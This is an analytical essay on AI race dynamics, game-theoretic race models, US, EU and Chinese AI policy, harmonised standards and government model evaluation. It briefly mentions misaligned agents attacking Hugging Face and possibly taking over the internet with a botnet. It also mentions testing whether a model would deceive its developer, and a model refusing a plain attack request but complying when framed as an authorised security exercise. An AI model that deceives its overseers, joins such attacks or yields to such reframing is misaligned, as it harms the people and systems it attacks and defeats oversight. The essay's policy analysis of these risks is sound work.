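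For rivalry to be a reason against safety rules, the rules must also slow developers down enough to affect who is ahead. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, argued that China was closing the gap, but not because the US had too much regulation. The US has few binding federal rules on frontier models and China has several on chatbots, yet by some measures Chinese models are just as capable, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Chips, money and talent also affect who is ahead, so this comparison can't show that rules don't slow developers down.

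Finally, the rival must be unwilling to accept similar limits. Sacks told Fox News that China had "already rejected" slowing down, and said of any promise China made that "we don't have trust and we can't verify," as quoted in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

Opponents of racing reply that it endangers the winner too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It also argues that a race would encourage secrecy, and that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind seemed worse. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that the winner-takes-all view raises the risk of conflict between the US and China, possibly over Taiwan.

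These opponents disagree with some others who worry about a race. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is, because both powers would then get the technology at about the same time and neither would upset the balance. Anthropic, by contrast, wants to avoid a close contest. In its preferred scenario for 2028, democracies have a "commanding lead" over China.

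### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model that helps to separate these claims. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and m, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

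A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is "enmity". A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while for a team with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When m is small, skill matters less and a team can gain a great deal by taking fewer precautions.

Suppose the teams are countries, each government decides how much safety to require, and nobody knows any country's capability, including their own. The countries are then all in the same position, so they choose the same level of safety, s, and each of the n countries wins with probability 1/n.

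Now one country lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/m. Each time it wins in a rival's place, its expected payoff rises from s(1 − e) to s, a gain of se. The benefit of the cut is therefore ε × se/m. On the other hand, the country would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it ε × 1/n. Countries have no reason to change their safety level when the two amounts are equal:

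se/m = 1/n, and therefore s = m/(ne)

If the formula gives more than 1, every country chooses total safety. The result matches the solution that Armstrong and colleagues published, in which m appears as the Greek letter µ. With m = 1, it gives these values:

| Countries | Enmity | Safety each chooses | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
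| 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 33% |

Adding a third country makes the race more dangerous because a country's own carelessness matters only if it wins, and it wins less often when it has more rivals. Lower enmity makes the race safer because countries have less reason to take risks just to stop a rival from winning.

In the two-country case with e = 1, if both countries begin with total safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. A country that cuts its safety to 0.9 raises its chance of winning to 0.595 and its payoff to about 0.54, so each has an incentive to cut. Once both have fallen to 0.5, each has a payoff of 0.25. If one of them then returns to total safety alone, it wins one race in eight and its payoff halves to 0.125. The risk of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%, because the less safe country usually wins. The model supports both Sacks's claim that a country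 loses by acting alone and his opponents' claim that both countries would be better off if neither raced.

Armstrong and colleagues also modelled the case where everyone knows everyone's capability. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. When e = 1, the leader uses its whole lead for safety, which is the most it can use without being overtaken. In a tie, it takes no precautions. This supports Anthropic's preference for a large lead, provided that the leader uses the lead for safety and that the struggle to get it does not raise enmity. It also supports the case for a truce, because the danger that an agreement could remove is greatest when the countries are level.

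### What the model leaves out

In the model, safety work only slows a team down, but some real safety work also improves the product. For example, if Wren's developer gets Wren to invent fewer answers, Wren becomes safer and easier to sell. If only a fraction k of safety work slows a team down, the score is c − ks, and the same derivation gives s = m/(nek). With m = 1, e = 1 and k = 0.5, two countries choose total safety (s = 1), instead of the 0.5 they would choose if all safety work slowed them down.

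Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long relied on a "race to the top", which *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes as companies competing on safety as well as speed. He later added that when recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, other companies become more interested in that practice. However, customers and recruits can only reward safety work they can see. A race most threatens work that may bring in no customers, such as months of testing whether a model would deceive its developer.

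The model also assumes that a team's precautions lower only its own score, but a law can affect competitors too. The EU's AI Act, for example, also burdens foreign developers that sell in Europe. If a rule lowers every competitor's score by the same amount, their ranking does not change. The race argument is therefore weaker against rules for products sold in a market than against rules for training and internal use, which mostly bind domestic developers.

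The model also leaves out how teams react to one another over time, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change how fast they advance capabilities at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When capabilities get too far ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing forever is not an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by changing course. In between, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the US and China.

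*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a similar pattern mathematically. Two players each commit to safe or unsafe development, and an unsafe player may lose everything. If that risk is below about 52%, both choose unsafe development; if it is above about 92%, both choose safe development; and in between, either outcome is stable. The finding that falling behind drives unsafe development is a warning to those who want a commanding lead, because a country that has fallen far behind may take more risks, and its models can do harm even if it never catches up.

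If these models are right, a government's view of the danger matters as much as its view of its rival. Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax", according to *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites NBC News. Someone who thinks the danger is small has no safety reason to slow down, whatever China does. By contrast, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone therefore loses security, but only because the formula leaves out the risk of a disaster.

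The models differ on whether secrecy reduces risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk of disaster for two teams with m = 1 and e = 1 rises from 50% to 67% when the teams learn their own capabilities, and stays at 67% when they also learn each other's. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. The results probably differ because rivals can respond to each other in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Armstrong and colleagues'. Real governments and companies can respond, so Fudenberg and Koh's result seems the better guide to policy.

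### Why the EU delayed its high-risk rules

The EU said it postponed its high-risk rules because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. Chatham House cites pressure from industry, fear of a US backlash and a wish not to stifle growth as reasons for the EU's wider turn from safety to "competitiveness".

The official explanation, that technical standards were late, fits the EU's choice of which rules to delay, although lawmakers have a reason to prefer it because a late document is less embarrassing than a concession to lobbyists. A company that sells a hiring tool needs those standards to know how to comply, and the EU postponed its duties instead of abolishing them. The EU did not change the duties for the most capable models, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*. A government whose main fear was falling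 behind in frontier AI might have relaxed those duties first.

The same choice could also have come from a wish to make European businesses more competitive. The high-risk rules affect European businesses in many industries. Europe has few frontier developers, so relaxing the duties for frontier models would mostly have helped foreign companies.

According to Chatham House, the digital industry's reported spending on lobbying in Brussels grew by more than 50% in the four years to 2025, reaching $175 million, but that figure covers all digital policy and doesn't show what the money achieved. Clearer evidence of national economic interests comes from before the Act was adopted, when France and Germany cited competitiveness and succeeded in weakening its requirements for foundation models, an earlier name for models like Wren. Late standards are the best-supported immediate cause of the 2026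 delay. Economic competition probably made governments more willing to accept the delay, but they are competing for growth and investment more than racing to build the most powerful model.

### Why the US turned from safety to competitiveness

The US government abruptly changed how it talked about AI in early 2025. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in his first week back in office, and Sacks later described the order as 100 pages of unnecessary and burdensome regulation. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President J.D. Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to the think tank ORF Middle East. Soon after, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

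Trump, Vance and Sacks all gave international competition as a reason for changing AI policy, and there is no need to doubt their sincerity. But the United States was already competing with China under Biden, whose administration issued the order on AI safety and also tried to control where advanced AI chips went, under a rule that Sacks condemned in his speech. The two administrations faced the same rival but chose different policies, so the change of president explains the timing better than anything China did.

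The law also changed less than the language did. Chatham House notes that Biden's order had put few binding limits on developers. There was little federal regulation of frontier models to remove, and the administration has since put much of its effort into stopping states from adding their own.

Parts of the industry have also pushed to override state AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated that doing so would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

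The industry is divided, however. Anthropic gave $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, according to Global Times. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI spoke in favour of a slower pace in September 2026, Trump called such efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the US. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies regarded the companies' warnings as overblown or self-serving. Lobbying by the leading developers did not determine his policy, though he did consult Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, whose business would suffer if developers slowed down.

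### Anthropic's pledge and the call to slow down

Companies race too, and it can be difficult to tell whether a company is responding to a foreign state or to a domestic competitor. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the company's own safety rules, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

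This condition closely resembles Armstrong and colleagues' result for teams that know one another's capabilities, in which the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. It is the best match between the model and the record. But the competitor could as easily be OpenAI as a Chinese company, and a developer that stops while others continue may lose customers and investors even if no government is racing. The changed pledge is therefore good evidence of rivalry between companies but weak evidence of rivalry between states.

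Seven months later, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which made progress much faster, and the July attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In 2023 he had seen little point in a slowdown, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them. He now argued that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

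Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. It left limits on the rate of progress to joint action, as one would expect from a company that believes it would lose by slowing down alone.

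Sacks replied that the companies did not need Washington's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Each company can slow down on its own, but Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows why that may not help much. In Gan's model, three labs race from an AI that can automate programming to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a common rule, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power goes into research lengthens the race to 69 months and cuts the risk to about 4%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway, and most of the benefit is lost.

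Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The difference between one lab's restraint and a common rule is more useful than the figures, and it suggests a weakness in the White House Accord of September 2026, under which developers accept audits but no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab still gains just as much by going faster.

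Amodei's proposal may also have served Anthropic's commercial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. A slower race could help it keep its lead, and Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. This motive does not explain why Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him, although public agreement required little of them.

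A more serious problem with Amodei's proposal is that it gives China little reason to slow down, because it is designed to keep China in second place. He wrote that global pacing would require China's cooperation, but also that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", and he asked the US to keep its restrictions on chip sales. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused him of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS.

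Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law that would include testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejected a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He therefore accepts much of Sacks's premise about China but not Sacks's conclusion about regulation.

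### Rivals that regulate anyway

Fear of falling behind a rival probably does not always lead states to weaken their rules. China, the rival that American officials cite most, requires security checks before many public chatbots can launch.

Domestic politics explains China's binding AI rules better than rivalry with other states does. The rules concentrate on public content, which matters to a government that wants to control political speech. They leave laboratories much freer to train new models, and to that extent they are compatible with a race. Competition can also give a state a reason to regulate. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, warned that AI could threaten the country's political and ideological security and singled out models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the Associated Press reported.

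American states have also kept passing AI laws while the federal government warned about China. The main examples are California's and New York's laws on frontier models. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026, which its governor signed after CCIA asked for a veto. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said states had stepped in because Congress had not acted (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

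A state legislature answers to voters who worry about children, jobs and fraud, and it does not conduct foreign policy. The new laws also slow developers relatively little. California's, for example, does not make them wait for approval. A supporter of the race argument could therefore say that the states have not yet tested it.

Federal pressure, based on the race argument, has had some effect on state legislation. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado narrowed its law before any court had ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC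 Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Colorado, the effect of federal pressure is hard to separate from that of industry pressure.

Voters may now be pushing in the opposite direction. Fiefia won his party's nomination for the state Senate with 69.5% of the vote four months after the White House letter, and he plans to bring his bill back. In November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Data centres are also a local issue, so the poll does not show that voters want stricter safety rules for models.

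The change in Congress has already affected one bill. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. Two weeks after the election, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published a revised outline that would leave stricter state laws in force.

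## Who writes the technical standards and runs the tests

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems mainly because the technical standards were late. Without these standards, a company may not know what it must do to comply. Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but doesn't specify a figure or a test.

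Take the company that builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of Wren. To check whether the tool is robust, someone must first decide what could go wrong, such as a misspelled word changing an applicant's rank. The testers then need a measure, such as the share of applicants who move more than five places when their CVs contain small errors, and a method, such as running 1,000 CVs with and without the errors. They also need to set a limit, perhaps 2%, before the test, because a company that sees the results first can always choose a limit that its tool passes.

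A technical standard can settle some or all of these points in advance. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission, so a company can skip a test it "should" run and still meet the standard, but not a test it "shall" run. Drafters often let the company set the limit, since an error rate that is tolerable in a film recommendation would be alarming in a medical device.

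### How a European standard gains legal force

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that a standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Since 1985, the EU has generally put only "essential requirements" into its product laws and left the technical detail to these standards. The Commission described the procedure for AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

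The procedure starts with a formal request from the Commission, which sent one to CEN and CENELEC in 2023, before the AI Act had passed, and replaced it in 2025. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has existed since 2021.

Experts appointed by the national bodies then write a draft in working groups. Commission officials attend and explain the law, but they do not draft or vote. An annex to each standard shows which clauses correspond to which articles of the Act.

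The national bodies then vote and comment on the draft in an enquiry. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, they had 12 weeks to do this for EN 18286, a standard on quality management, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. A formal vote on the final text normally follows, but in 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that delayed AI standards could skip it after a positive enquiry to save time. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. If the bodies skip the vote, they deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version, so companies may have to work with a text with known faults.

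The Commission reviews the finished standard against a checklist, which requires, for example, that the wording leave no room for arbitrary choices and that the tests be reproducible. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. If it fails, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", though in February it had no plans to do so.

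Once a standard is cited in the Official Journal, the law presumes that a system that meets it also meets the requirements the standard covers. This is called a "presumption of conformity". The hiring company would no longer have to persuade a regulator that its chosen test was good enough. It could still ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, much as a model provider can decline to sign the Code of Practice. Providers of hiring tools and most other stand-alone high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so the presumption does not mean that an outside laboratory has examined the product.

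### What is finished and what is late

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* calls it the first harmonised standard for quality management of high-risk AI. Several other important standards went to enquiry as drafts in May 2026.

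| Standard | Subject | Progress | Listed publication date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted in July 2026, cited in October | Already published |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Reached enquiry in May 2026 | No date given here |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Reached enquiry in May 2026, about eight months late | January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, or keeping records of what a system does | Reached enquiry in May 2026, about fifteen months late | May 2027 |

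The cybersecurity dates come from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, and the logging dates come from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. The risk management draft is CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public website on quality and standards, lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. The published total overstates the committee's progress because it includes technical reports, which inform readers but set no requirements, and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

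EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system. The hiring company can use the standard to organise responsibilities, records and testing, but it would have to look elsewhere to find out how robust its tool must be. When the Commission cited EN 18286, no harmonised standard under the Act yet specified this. The claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything" is therefore too generous.

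The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. If the logging standard appears in May 2027 and takes as long to be cited, companies will have roughly three months to apply it before the deadline. Another delay as long as the one it has already had would push the standard well past the deadline.

This work does little to help Wren's developer as a model provider. The European Commission's request covers high-risk systems, so for general-purpose models the Code of Practice takes the place of harmonised standards.

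### Who has a say in JTC 21

In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that harmonised standards form part of EU law and found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The people who write these standards still do much of their work in private. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients.

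The Commission replied that, according to a questionnaire in JTC 21, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts. But it said it held no official statistics, and that the committee's online platform showed only which national body had appointed each expert. A questionnaire may miss people who do not answer it, and an "independent" expert may have industry clients. Outsiders therefore cannot settle the dispute. Even an accurate headcount would not show who wrote the text, because that depends heavily on who has time to attend the meetings.

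The Commission defends a central role for industry because companies have the technical expertise and will have to use the standards. Four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers have special rights but no vote. They can observe the main committee, send experts to working groups, and publish opinions that national bodies see before they vote (CEN-CENELEC, 2026).

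The EU pays consumer and trade union groups to take part in standard-setting. Its grants average €1.37 million a year for the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), but the money covers all standards, not just those on AI. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, so large companies do not hold every important post.

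ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards bodies for details. The Commission argues that early drafts and minutes are not yet law and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho (2026), asked to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open. On 27 November she formally asked the Commission for more transparency, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

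### International, American and Chinese standards bodies

Companies outside Europe also have many documents to choose from. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and reports that companies are unsure which ones to follow.

Three other bodies matter most here. SC 42 is the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Commerce Department. TC260 is the Chinese cybersecurity committee that published the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0.

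| Body | Who decides | How companies and states gain influence | Work relevant to frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | National standards bodies, by vote | They send experts, propose projects and lead the drafting | General standards on AI terms, risk and management |
| NIST | The agency, usually after public comment | Companies comment and join projects; the administration sets priorities | A 2024 profile on generative AI; draft guidance on misuse of powerful models |
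| TC260 | A committee under state authorities | Companies and universities help to draft; regulators guide the work | Framework 3.0; security requirements for public generative AI services |

In SC 42, the United States, China and Luxembourg have one vote each. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating members vote for or against a draft and nobody else votes, eight opponents can block it. A company has no vote, but its employees can join several national delegations. Whoever volunteers to edit a draft has considerable control over its wording.

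NIST doesn't need foreign governments to agree to its guidelines, but it depends on the US administration. Faveri and colleagues note that Biden's executive order, which Trump later revoked, directed NIST to write guidelines for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's guidance is voluntary, and the framework lets developers decide how much risk to tolerate.

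TC260 has gone further than the others in setting pass marks. Under its 2024 security requirements for generative AI services, providers must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer, which stops a provider from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything.

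These figures make the Chinese requirements easier to check than "appropriate robustness", but they do not make them stricter about frontier risks. Many of the questions concern political content and discrimination. A model could pass and still be able to deceive its developer or help with a cyberattack.

### Certifying a company and testing a model

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI. Published in 2023, it requires the organisation to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct problems. If Wren's developer wants a certificate, an auditor interviews its staff and inspects its records. The auditor might ask whether the engineers fixed the last jailbreak and who decides whether one is serious.

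The auditor does not have to try any jailbreaks. Suppose 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed against Wren and 20% against a competitor's model. Both developers could hold the certificate if each had assessed the problem, recorded its decision and followed its own procedures. Unlike a single test, a certificate is useful evidence that somebody is responsible for safety and that the work will continue after a release, but it does not show whether the model is safe.

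The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not support Article 17 of the AI Act, finding that the standard and the Act had different aims and defined "risk" differently. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, so a lawsuit or a missed opportunity can count. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and is mainly concerned with harm to people. A hiring tool that quietly rejects good applicants over 50 might pose little risk to the company's objectives but a serious risk to the applicants.

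Smith writes that quality in EN 18286 means compliance with the whole Act. But EN 18286 is a standard for managing a company, and the Commission's checklist is generally about requirements for a product's design and properties. Those requirements will have to come from the other standards on the list.

### Government evaluators

Standards bodies specify how to test AI models but rarely test frontier models themselves. Governments have set up separate institutions to do that testing, and many of these institutions work together in an international network.

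The US institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside NIST. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and made it the industry's main government contact for testing. CAISI focuses on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and also assesses foreign models, including Chinese ones. Companies take part voluntarily. The department also asked CAISI to defend American companies against foreign regulation that the department considers burdensome.

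The UK's institute also began as an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would work on crime and national security and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its staff had already been studying cyberattacks and chemical and biological dangers and continued to do so, so the new name mostly signalled which topics the institute would leave to others.

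The American change went further because it combined testing with the promotion of US industry. Foreign governments may reasonably wonder whether CAISI would be as frank about an American model as about a Chinese one, which gives them a reason to want their own evaluators or to ask for the test data. This concern is not evidence that any particular test was biased.

Unlike the other two, the EU AI Office can demand access to a model and penalise a provider that does not comply. It also helps shape the rules it enforces. Seven European Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, and five of them work in the AI Office unit that oversees compliance with the Act. Their presence helps the drafters understand the law and lets the regulator spot an unusable standard early.

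China's closest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and represents China in discussions abroad. It is not a regulator, and the CAC keeps the power to act against a service. The word "development" in its name fits the Chinese government's long-standing position that countries should pursue safety and economic development together.

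### Why two institutes can disagree about Wren

Suppose Institute A and Institute B both test whether Wren can break into computers, using the same 40 practice networks. Without its filters, Wren has a 10% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt. The filters block half of all attempts at random, which lowers the chance to 5%.

Institute A tests the service as customers receive it and gives Wren one attempt at each network. Institute B asks the developer to switch off the filters and gives Wren ten attempts. If p is the chance of success on one attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

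1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For Institute B, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The expected results for all four combinations are:

| | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on | 2 of 40 networks | 16 of 40 networks |
| Filters off | 4 of 40 networks | 26 of 40 networks |

Institute A reports that Wren broke into 2 networks, and Institute B reports that it broke into 26. Both ran their tests correctly. A's result is a fair guide to what an ordinary customer could do with one request. B's is a better guide to what a patient attacker could do after getting around the filters or stealing the weights. In this example, the number of attempts also affects the result more than the filters do, which readers would miss if the institutes published only their totals.

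In real tests, extra attempts may add less than the formula predicts. Some networks may be too difficult for Wren no matter how often it tries, and a good filter may detect the same attack all ten times.

The institutes could also give Wren different tools. A model that can run programs and read the results will usually get further than one that can only write advice. The prompt also matters because Wren might refuse a plain request to attack a network but agree if the testers describe an authorised security exercise. If Institute A used beginner puzzles and Institute B used copies of company networks, even equal scores would mean different things.

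Each institute then has to decide what score counts as dangerous. If both set the threshold at success on half of the networks, B will raise the alarm and A will not. If both set it at 70%, neither will, even though B's measurements are the same.

Two institutes can run the same test on the same model and get different results by chance. With the filters off and one attempt per network, Wren would break into four networks on average, but about 97% of such tests would give a result from one to eight. One institute could therefore report one success while another reported eight.

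## How companies choose between one global standard and regional ones

A developer that faces different rules and tests in each market can follow the strictest rules everywhere, build separate versions, or stay out of some markets. Suppose Wren's developer adds a safeguard to comply with EU law and leaves it on for everyone. The EU law then also changes what the chatbot does in Kenya, although Kenya's parliament never voted on that law.

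Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this spread of European rules the "Brussels effect". In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) argued that the EU could regulate companies worldwide without any other state's agreement, in fields from competition and privacy to health and the environment. Her theory, written ten years before ChatGPT appeared, sets five conditions for the effect, and general-purpose models meet some of them better than others.

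### Bradford's five conditions

A company will accept a costly rule only if leaving the market would cost it more, so the EU's influence depends on the size of its market. With about 450 million residents, many of whom can afford a subscription, the EU is large enough to matter to any developer. However, every extra user of a hosted model takes up computing power, so a developer short of chips can serve American customers first and lose little by making Europeans wait.

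The EU must also have the capacity to enforce its rules. The AI Office has strong legal powers but few staff, and checking answers from about thirty companies takes far more people than sending the questions. The office hasn't completed a case against a large developer, so its capacity to enforce the rules is largely untested.

The next condition is that the EU has the political will to set stricter rules than other jurisdictions. It has shown that will so far for frontier models, by passing the AI Act and keeping the duties for those models when it postponed the rules for high-risk systems. But the delay gives companies some reason to think that lobbying for another one is worthwhile.

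The rules must then apply to something that cannot easily move, which Bradford calls an "inelastic" target. An investor can shift money to another country, but a teacher in Lyon will not emigrate to get a different chatbot. If Wren's developer wants customers in Lyon, it cannot escape the AI Act by training Wren in Texas or Singapore. But lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models that a developer uses only in its own laboratory, and a developer could keep that work outside Europe, which would be regulatory arbitrage.

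Bradford's remaining condition, "non-divisibility", is the hardest to apply to AI. A European standard becomes a global one only if the company finds it illegal, technically impossible or too expensive to treat Europe separately. A chemical manufacturer, for example, may not want to run two production lines. Developers are unlikely to repeat pre-training for each market, so Wren's developer would almost certainly apply a European rule on training data worldwide. It wouldn't need to repeat a dangerous-capability test for each market either, because a finding about whether Wren can help with a biological weapon would hold in Kenya as well as in France.

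Companies can vary filters, settings and release dates by region much more easily than they can vary training and testing. X, for example, limited Grok's images country by country. The Brussels effect should therefore be strong for rules about training and testing but weak for rules about what users may see or do.

### Company practice and copied laws

The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* distinguishes two ways European rules spread. Companies may choose to apply EU standards outside the EU, or foreign governments may adopt EU laws as their own. Bradford's conditions explain the companies' behaviour. Governments have other motives, such as avoiding the work of drafting a law from scratch.

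If Wren's developer voluntarily applies a European safeguard in Kenya, users there are protected, but the developer can remove the safeguard at any time and no Kenyan authority can object. Copying the AI Act would give a Kenyan authority grounds to object, provided it had enough staff to detect the removal. However, the developer might then decide that Kenya was too small a market to justify complying.

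Governments have copied the EU most in data protection. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) cites a study that found strong signs of such copying outside Europe, as governments tried to keep their access to the European market. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them a concrete reason to do so, because European companies can send personal data freely to a country if the European Commission judges that its law protects the data adequately. The AI Act offers no such benefit to countries that copy its rules on frontier models.

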